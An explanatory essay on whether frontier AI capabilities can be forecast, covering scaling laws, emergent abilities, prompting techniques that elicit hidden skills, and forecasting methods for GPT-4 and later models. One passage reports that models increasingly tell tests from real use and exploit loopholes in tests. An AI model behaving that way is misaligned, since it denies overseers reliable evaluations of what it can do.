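# Frontier AI as an opaque general-purpose technology with unknown limits and sudden advances

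## What frontier AI is and what the description says about it

Frontier AI refers to general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A single model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program, translate a letter and work through a graduate physics problem. Writers often describe these models as black boxes that serve almost any purpose, have no known upper limit and improve in jumps. If this description is right, it explains why nobody can predict with much confidence what the next model will be able to do.

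The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* defines the term as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that qualified in 2023 therefore stops qualifying once better ones exist. The definition also excludes powerful specialized models such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The line between specialized and general-purpose models is not quite settled, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of its type to related problems, such as how proteins interact. Most of the argument over the description, however, concerns models that started from language.

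### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large arithmetic formula with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The formula consists of simple units ("neurons") arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. One neuron can do very little, but many layers of them, each working on the output of the layer before, can pick out quite abstract patterns. In an image network, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The edge detectors form during training without anyone programming them.

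Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers collect an enormous body of text and other data, filter it, and run it through the network piece by piece. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program compares these probabilities with the word that came next. The training loss measures how poor the guess was, and is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. If that probability was one in four, the loss is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4); at one in two it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. The program then works out, for every weight, which small change would have lowered the loss, makes all those changes at once, and goes on to the next batch of text.

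This procedure gets its power from repetition. A pretraining run keeps tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing alone costs about $500 million for a frontier model, and that the training compute (the total number of calculations) of the largest runs is probably more than 10^26.

Learning to predict the next word gives a network broad skills because text covers so much. Whatever helps the network follow a proof or a program also helps it predict the next line. The UK government likewise noted that a model that predicts code and mathematics very well is more likely to be good at solving programming puzzles and mathematics problems. This is a correlation, though, and much of the later dispute is about how strong it is.

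Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then refine it with further training. They may use selected examples from one field, such as radiology, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. In one version of reinforcement learning, people judge the answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. In another, a program checks whether a sum is correct or whether code runs. Automatic checking suits mathematics and programming, and it has helped to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

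The relative importance of these stages has changed. In 2023 the UK government wrote that pretraining used the vast majority of the computing and gave a model most of its core abilities. By the start of 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that improvements came increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, though larger pretraining runs still helped. Forecasters who could concentrate on the size of the next pretraining run in 2023 now have several inputs to follow, which may grow at different rates.

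The last step takes place outside the network. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a store of notes or a computer on which it can run code, and they wrap it in ordinary software ("scaffolding") that lets it plan and take a series of actions. The result is called an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains models such as GPT-5. A system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision is called an AI agent. Better tools, better scaffolding or a better-worded request can bring out abilities that a model did not show before, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this elicitation. Because of it, the word "capability" is reserved for what a model can do under the best available conditions, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so.

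Developers choose the structure of the network, the training data, the measure of error, the tasks that earn a reward and when to stop training, but they do not write the model's abilities. In a conventional translation program, someone typed in the dictionary and the rules of grammar, and a patient reader could find them there. A frontier model translates because translation, or something that serves as translation, turned out to reduce its error during training.

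Developers can partly predict and influence what a model will learn to do. A company that rewards a model for correct proofs expects it to get better at mathematics. Developers can also prevent some abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats. But developers exert this influence by choosing what a model trains on and what earns a reward, which leaves plenty of room for abilities that nobody intended.

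### The four claims

The description contains four claims: frontier AI is opaque, it is general-purpose, its limits are unknown, and it advances suddenly. Each of these properties makes prediction hard in a different way.

Calling frontier AI a "black box" is a claim that it is opaque. The image is slightly misleading, because developers can inspect every weight in a model. But a model spreads what it has learned across a great many neurons, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues judge that interpretability methods, which try to do this, still rest on large simplifying assumptions. Companies also disclose little about their training data and keep some of their strongest models in-house. Disclosure would remove this secrecy, but it would not explain why a network gave a particular answer.

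Because frontier models are opaque, forecasters can't calculate what a model will be able to do the way an engineer can calculate an aircraft's range from its drawings. They must wait for the model and test it. Tests show only what someone thought to look for, and according to the UK government, researchers and users frequently found abilities that testing before release had missed. Even a full explanation of today's model would help forecast the next one only if it revealed regularities that carry over from one training run to another.

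"General-purpose" has two meanings that are easily confused. A general-purpose model can perform, or readily adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. Economists use "general-purpose technology" for something that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI as "increasingly considered a general-purpose technology", comparable in breadth to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A model could meet the first definition but not the economists' if few firms found a use for it.

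Frontier models can do so many kinds of tasks that forecasters have an open-ended list of abilities to predict. For a chess program, they need to predict only its strength at chess, but a frontier model has thousands of abilities, including some for which no test exists. These abilities do not all improve together. Leading systems do very well at some difficult tasks while failing at others that look easier, a pattern that researchers call "jagged".

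The claim that frontier AI has no known ceiling needs the most careful wording, because it describes what people know and doesn't support the much stronger claim that the technology has no ceiling. Bengio and colleagues draw a comparison with passenger aircraft in a scenario where AI progress stalls. Aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. The rise itself revealed no limit, but it didn't prove that there was none, and it was little help in predicting speeds in 1970.

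Evidence for one kind of limit on AI is not evidence for another. The United Nations panel records that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by 2026. The benchmark is now "saturated", meaning that scores can hardly rise further even if the models keep improving, so it doesn't show that their abilities have reached a limit. A limit on ability might lie at the level of human experts, or come from the supply of chips, energy and data, or from some theoretical result. Because no such limit is known, forecasts have a wide range at the upper end. Bengio and colleagues regard a plateau, continued progress at the recent rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

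Finally, "sudden advances" can mean a jump in one ability or a jump in overall progress, and the first can happen without the second. Suppose a test contains 100 tasks, and models go from complete failure to complete success on each task at a different amount of training compute. If five tasks flip with every doubling of compute, the total score rises by a steady five points per doubling. A forecaster could use that trend to predict the total score, but not whether the next model will be able to do a particular task, such as finding flaws in banking software, because the score on that task stays at zero until a model fully succeeds.

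Real abilities are messier than that, and researchers dispute how many of them flip in this way. Those that seem to are called emergent abilities. They are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller models' scores. A discontinuity, as the term is used here, is a different event, a jump in overall progress in which a new model lands well above the earlier trend on most things at once. Its size is naturally measured in time, as in "a year and a half of progress at the old rate". The toy example has 100 emergent abilities and no discontinuity, yet evidence for emergent abilities is often presented as evidence for discontinuities.

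None of the four claims entails the others. A kettle of water is opaque, since nobody can follow the individual molecules, and it begins to boil suddenly, yet anyone with a thermometer can predict when. Opacity and suddenness make prediction impossible only if there are no regularities at a higher level. Whether frontier AI has such regularities, and whether they extend to the abilities people care about, are empirical questions.

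### The description in official writing

Governments took up the description in 2023. The UK published a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, along with a longer companion, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which drew on more than 50 experts. Neither is a statement of government policy. Together they contain all four claims in the description. Generality is part of the definition of frontier AI. The annex says that even the builders of frontier models "cannot fully explain their inner workings". It reports that some experts expected more compute and data to keep producing breakthroughs, while others thought this scaling must reach limits. It describes past progress as a mix of leaps and slower periods.

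Both papers make more cautious claims than the popular version does. The UK government wrote that average performance across many tasks was fairly predictable from scaling laws (fitted formulas that link a model's loss to its size, data and compute), and that only specific new abilities were unpredictable. It added that the interpretation of the apparent jumps was contested. The papers are now out of date as accounts of the technology. They describe development costs in the tens of millions of pounds and agents that mostly got stuck in loops.

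The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, is the current statement of this description. Countries at the Bletchley summit asked for the series to give a shared account of the science to policymakers, who often have to make decisions before the evidence is available. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members to its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report carries no government's endorsement and recommends no policy. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so its list of things AI cannot do applies to late 2025.

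Bengio and colleagues stay close to the 2023 position on the four claims. They write that model outputs "cannot yet be reliably explained", that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. Strikingly, this much of the account survived even though the models changed greatly. However, the official documents should be treated as independent evidence only with caution, because Bengio also sat on the review panel for the 2023 discussion paper and co-chairs the United Nations panel. The agreement between them shows that the description is respectable among experts, but does not show that it is correct.

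There are three competing views of frontier AI. The first is that new capabilities cannot be foreseen, the second is that progress is regular and can be forecast, and the third is that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology whose effects will arrive only as fast as people adopt it. Their proponents disagree about how much researchers can understand of a model's internal workings, how well its abilities transfer to new tasks, whether sudden advances occur in single abilities or across the whole frontier, whether there is any foreseeable limit to progress, and how accurate past forecasts have been.

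## The case that new capabilities cannot be foreseen

The best version of this view accepts that AI progress is regular in one respect. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how training loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. The loss follows a power law, so each doubling of compute lowers it by about the same percentage. Yet in the same models, the researchers write, "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time". They worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and had good reason to want accurate forecasts.

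Developers can predict a model's average loss without being able to predict when it will learn a particular task. Any one task is a tiny part of the training text, so a model can learn to add while its average loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

They give three examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the small versions of DeepMind's Gopher stayed under 30%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose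 from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

These examples are not equally strong. A rise from 6% to 13% still leaves most of the programs wrong. The GPT-3 and Gopher figures compare models that are very far apart in size, so a steep but smooth climb between them would look the same as a jump. Researchers also dispute how much of the effect comes from the way tests are scored. The examples still support the narrower claim that a developer whose largest model scored under 1% on addition could not have extrapolated from that score.

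An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for it. This can happen even without a sudden jump in performance, since a language model accepts questions on any subject. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this, and the researchers think nobody should use them for it. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm built to predict reoffending. The model also had a similar racial bias. When the description included race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

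Because average performance is predictable, a company can estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly what it will gain, which makes the investment much less risky. The company can therefore have good reasons to build and release a model without knowing most of what the model can do.

### Two routes to a surprise

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used these observations to argue for government oversight. Its contributors included academics and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which a model may acquire a dangerous ability, before or after its release, that its developers neither predicted nor noticed.

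Unexpected capabilities can emerge from training, when a new model turns out to do something its smaller predecessors could not, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi. They can also emerge after the model is built, through elicitation or when customers train it a little further on their own data. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. Even a perfect method for predicting the results of training would miss many of the capabilities that appear later.

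Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looks like a recent example of training producing an unexpected capability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill at finding software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

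However, the case is weaker than it looks, because people could have foreseen this kind of ability, even if they may not have foreseen how good Mythos would be. The researcher Beren Millidge, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), suspects that Anthropic trained for the skill deliberately, which would make it a surprise only to outsiders. Even on DeepLearning.AI's account, anyone who knew that the model was getting much better at writing code could have guessed that it would get better at breaking code. The institute described a field that was already improving rapidly, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of security benchmarks.

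### How a prompt can uncover an ability

The evidence for late discovery is better, and the clearest example is the addition of large numbers. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers for each piece. It therefore does the same amount of computation before it starts to answer, however hard the problem is. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this partly explains why models that could write simple programs failed at long sums. Addition is especially awkward because the leftmost digit of the answer can depend on carries from every other column, and the model has to write that digit first.

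Their remedy was to let the model write out its working on a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, it first writes that 9 plus 7 is 16, so the last digit is 6 and 1 carries over. It then writes that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 8, and gives the answer, 86. Each step is small enough for the fixed stack of layers to handle. The text also serves as a memory, since the model reads the earlier lines before it writes the next.

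Nye and colleagues trained models on 100,000 additions of up to eight digits and tested them on sums with nine and ten digits. Models trained on answers alone failed completely on the longer sums, while those trained with the intermediate steps improved with size. A prompt could also help without extra training. Given four examples with answers alone, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly, compared with 20.1% when the examples included the steps.

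Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then found that the examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, without changing the model. An OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. Scores on commonsense questions did not improve. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the arithmetic skill must already have been in the weights.

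Small differences in the wording of a prompt changed scores considerably. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that "Let's think" scored 57.5% on MultiArith, while a longer sentence found by automated search scored 82.0%.

Zhou, Nova and colleagues got the most striking result with large numbers in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022). They used Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, without retraining it. Their prompt contained three worked additions with answers of at most five digits, and it spelled out every rule to remove ambiguity. A reader who saw only 182 + 376, where the tens column produces a carry and the units column does not, could just as well infer that the tens column always carries. On sums with 19-digit answers, the detailed prompt raised accuracy from 9.5% to 90.5%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers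 planted an error in every step of the worked examples, which is good evidence that the model was following the procedure in the prompt.

The same model, Codex, did extremely badly at adding long numbers when prompted with the plain scratchpad layout. A careful tester in 2022 who knew about step-by-step working could have tried this obvious version of it and concluded that Codex could not add them.

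Zhou and colleagues' prompt states the method for addition, so it is partly fair to say that they taught the model to add rather than discovered that it could. That objection does not apply to Kojima's single-sentence prompt, which states no method. The distinction also hardly matters for misuse, because any user can type either prompt.

### What elicitation is worth in compute

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a certain score with some technique, and without the technique a model would need a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score. The "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ divided by C.

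On the math benchmark GSM8K, step-by-step prompting improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times as much compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes about 16 months, so the prompting gain was equivalent to about 16 months of compute growth on tasks where the technique helps.

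Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques of several kinds. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on at least one benchmark:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 times higher |
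| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| 100 attempts, with a second model choosing the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and could often give only a lower bound. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't mean the model is as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because most of these techniques help with a narrow range of tasks. When they repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting on more recent models, the gains were smaller.

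Even so, the low one-off costs make new techniques harder to predict. Very few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, but thousands can try out prompts and tools, and any of them may find the next technique. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers would apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to leave room for techniques not yet discovered.

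Many of these techniques work only on large models. Step-by-step prompting does little for small ones, so researchers who try it on a small, cheap model may see no benefit and give up. The two sources of surprise can therefore overlap, because a larger model can have a new ability that appears only with the right prompt.

### How the four properties reinforce one another

Because frontier models are opaque, developers must rely on tests, which are much better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, gives the example of a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those tests. Even if the tests were a fair sample of everything users will ask, a clean result would still be compatible,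 at the usual 95% confidence, with lies in about 3% of conversations, or 30,000 in a million. In practice the tests are not a fair sample, because users ask things that no tester thought of. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company must "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of what a model can do.

Because frontier models are general-purpose, the list of possible tests is endless. Anderljung and colleagues consider exhaustive testing nearly impossible for this reason, and CFG compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Testers also cannot safely drop a task from the list by assuming that no model will ever manage it, because the models' capabilities have no known limit.

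If abilities can appear between one model and the next, tests that find no dangerous abilities in today's model are weak evidence about its successor, which has to be tested afresh. Bengio and colleagues add that the tests themselves have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

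### Which steps survive if a property is weaker

The argument is strong if all four properties hold fully, but some may not. Different steps of the argument also depend on different properties.

If researchers could fully understand a finished model, they could list many of its hidden abilities before release, which would solve many of the problems with testing. The next model could still surprise them, and so could what people later achieve by connecting the current model to tools not yet invented.

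If abilities improve gradually and never jump, forecasters could extend the trend for every measured ability, which would remove most of the surprise from training. The surprise from elicitation would remain. MultiArith scores rose by 61 percentage points with no change in the model, which no one could have predicted from a curve of performance against model size. Unmeasured abilities would also remain a problem, as in the reoffending experiment.

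The argument from generality requires abilities that are both numerous and partly independent of one another. If thousands of abilities all rose and fell together, a few tests could stand in for the rest. Ganguli and colleagues themselves observe that lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks. This counts somewhat against the argument, because abilities are easier to predict the more closely they follow a common trend.

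The unknown limits of frontier AI matter least to this case, because even if forecasters knew how far progress could go, they could not tell from that alone which abilities would appear along the way.

Abilities that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. In most of these examples, nobody had made a careful prediction that then failed. Researchers noticed the ability afterwards and were surprised. Some surprises also happen only once, because any competent tester now asks a model to work in steps, and reasoning models do so without being asked. Anderljung and colleagues evidently see some hope for prediction, because they want developers to estimate a model's abilities before training it, partly through experiments on smaller versions. Their case supports the claim that nobody can yet foresee specific abilities reliably, but it does not show that nobody ever will.

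Experts disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will make them easier to forecast. They give the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose from 9.5% to 90.5% once people prompted models to work step by step. A forecaster who tracked only the size of models would not have foreseen this. Nye and colleagues' 2021 paper might have led a forecaster to expect a large gain from better prompts, though probably not one this large.

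## The case that progress is regular and can be forecast

Proponents of the opposing view argue that AI looks erratic only to people who track the wrong quantity. They track the training loss and expect abilities to follow its smooth curve. Ganguli and colleagues accepted the curve but doubted that anyone could use it to predict specific abilities. The dispute is about how much a forecaster can infer from the loss.

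Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a forceful version of this case in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he treats loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, as the main measure of the general ability that pretraining creates. He also published OpenAI's own figures for loss, measured on company code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year.

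### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known version of the law. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and recorded the final loss of each. They then fitted a formula that gives the loss from two numbers a developer chooses before training:

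L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B set the scale of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

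Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, ten times as many parameters divides the size penalty by about 2.2 (10^0.34), and ten times as much text divides the data penalty by about 1.9.

Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 406.4 divided by (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083. Its data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.937. The same arithmetic shows what a developer would gain by scaling up:

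| Model | Training compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10 times the parameters | 10 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| 10 times the data | 10 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 |
| 10 times both | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Increasing both the parameters and the training tokens tenfold lowers the loss by about 0.12. This requires a hundred times more compute, because training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. A further hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.06.

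A drop of 0.12 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. These small gains multiply along a text, so the larger model would give a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 200,000 times higher than Chinchilla would.

The law held up when Hoffmann and colleagues used it to design a new model, Chinchilla. Many developers were then following a 2020 scaling law, under which extra compute should go mostly to bigger models. A tenfold increase in compute called for 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute DeepMind had used for Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

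This result is good evidence for the law because the prediction came before the training run and went against common practice. But the earlier law also described a smooth fall in loss, and developers who followed it trained models that were too large for their data, so forecasters can still get the shape of a smooth curve wrong.

The constants in the worked example are uncertain too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The published formula fitted these results badly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the trillions, and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early. Refitting the formula gave E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With the full refitted constants, ten times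 more parameters and data would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.09, nearly 30% less than in the table.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

The most famous forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler law for loss, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and b is negative. The data came from small models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to the full model without using any results from the run. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

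OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that work), averaged over the problems, rather than the pass rate itself. With the minus sign removed, this average shrank roughly as a power of compute.

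A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose the average negative natural logarithm of the pass rate is 4 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The typical pass rates are then about 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Someone who knew only the first rate would hardly expect the last from a model with a thousand times more compute, even though the logarithms follow a simple rule.

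OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before the model finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method leaves out the hardest problems, because researchers can extrapolate a pass rate only if small models succeed at least occasionally. This is a serious limitation, since the problems that small models never solve matter most to anyone worried about new abilities.

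OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even though the result went the other way. Among several smaller models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Outsiders could not have made these forecasts, because they lacked OpenAI's family of similar small models and OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so readers have to trust its claim that it made the predictions first.

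### From loss to a task score

OpenAI went straight from compute to a coding score. A more common method has two steps: the forecaster first predicts the loss from the compute, then converts the loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual conversion, which is an S-shaped curve. One way to write it is:

score = c + h / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here c is the score from guessing, h is the most a model can score above guessing, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between c and c + h, and k sets how steep the curve is. As the loss falls past m, the score climbs from c towards c + h.

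This conversion is the weaker part of the method. *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes that the fitted curve is sensitive to the fitting program's settings. This problem is worst when all the available models still score at chance. Take a test with four options per question, so that c is 25% and h is 75%, and let k be 40. If the halfway point m is 1.85, a model with a loss of 2.00 scores 25.2%. If m is 1.80 or 1.75, it scores 25.0%. No realistic test could distinguish these three curves using only models with losses of 2.00 or more. But at a loss of 1.81, the curves give scores of 87%, 55% and 31%. A forecaster could therefore know the next model's loss exactly and still be unable to predict whether it will pass.

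*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets 50%, the model answers incorrectly, though its loss on the right answer is the same. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore also predict how the remaining probability will be split among the wrong options.

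Finally, average loss can fall while some abilities get worse. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects on MMLU and tied in two, but it did worse in four. It scored 32% in college mathematics, against Gopher's 37%. Some of these differences may be chance, because each subject has relatively few questions.

Despite these difficulties, there is direct evidence that loss and scores can be very closely linked. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on repeated text and some on paraphrased text. On every task they tested, all the runs fell on a single curve of score against loss. Once the researchers knew a model's loss, its size and training recipe added little information about its score. These models are tiny by frontier standards, though, and fitting a curve to finished models is easier than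 predicting how it continues beyond them.

Pachocki concedes this last point, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a harsher verdict on OpenAI's graph from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Neither statement rules out that the loss itself was predictable.

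### Better signals than the average loss

One possible remedy is to replace the average loss with a measure closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and check how well it predicts each next token. The model doesn't have to solve the problem itself, so models that fail every question on a test may still differ measurably in how well they predict the solutions.

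The researchers used ten such measures, including how highly the model ranked the expert's token and how uncertain the model was. They combined each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as counting rare ones more, and tested the resulting 80 "proxy metrics" on three tasks.

Patel and colleagues first used the metrics to rank 18 existing models on six hard tests in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They chose how to combine the metrics using four of the tests, then checked the ranking on the other two. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 means none, the combined metrics averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. This suggests that a single loss figure is not enough, at least for comparing models from different developers that have had different later training.

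They also used very small models to choose between 25 collections of training text for a model with 1 billion parameters. The best metric ranked more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. A developer would need about 10,000 times more compute to do as well by testing small models on the tasks themselves.

Their last experiment was a true extrapolation. Taking checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The errors, in percentage points, varied a lot from test to test:

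| Test | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metrics more than halved the average error, but loss or compute did better on five of the ten tests, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which five. A good fit to past data also does not guarantee a good forecast. On HellaSwag, the curve based on loss fitted the early checkpoints well but missed the final score by more than nine points.

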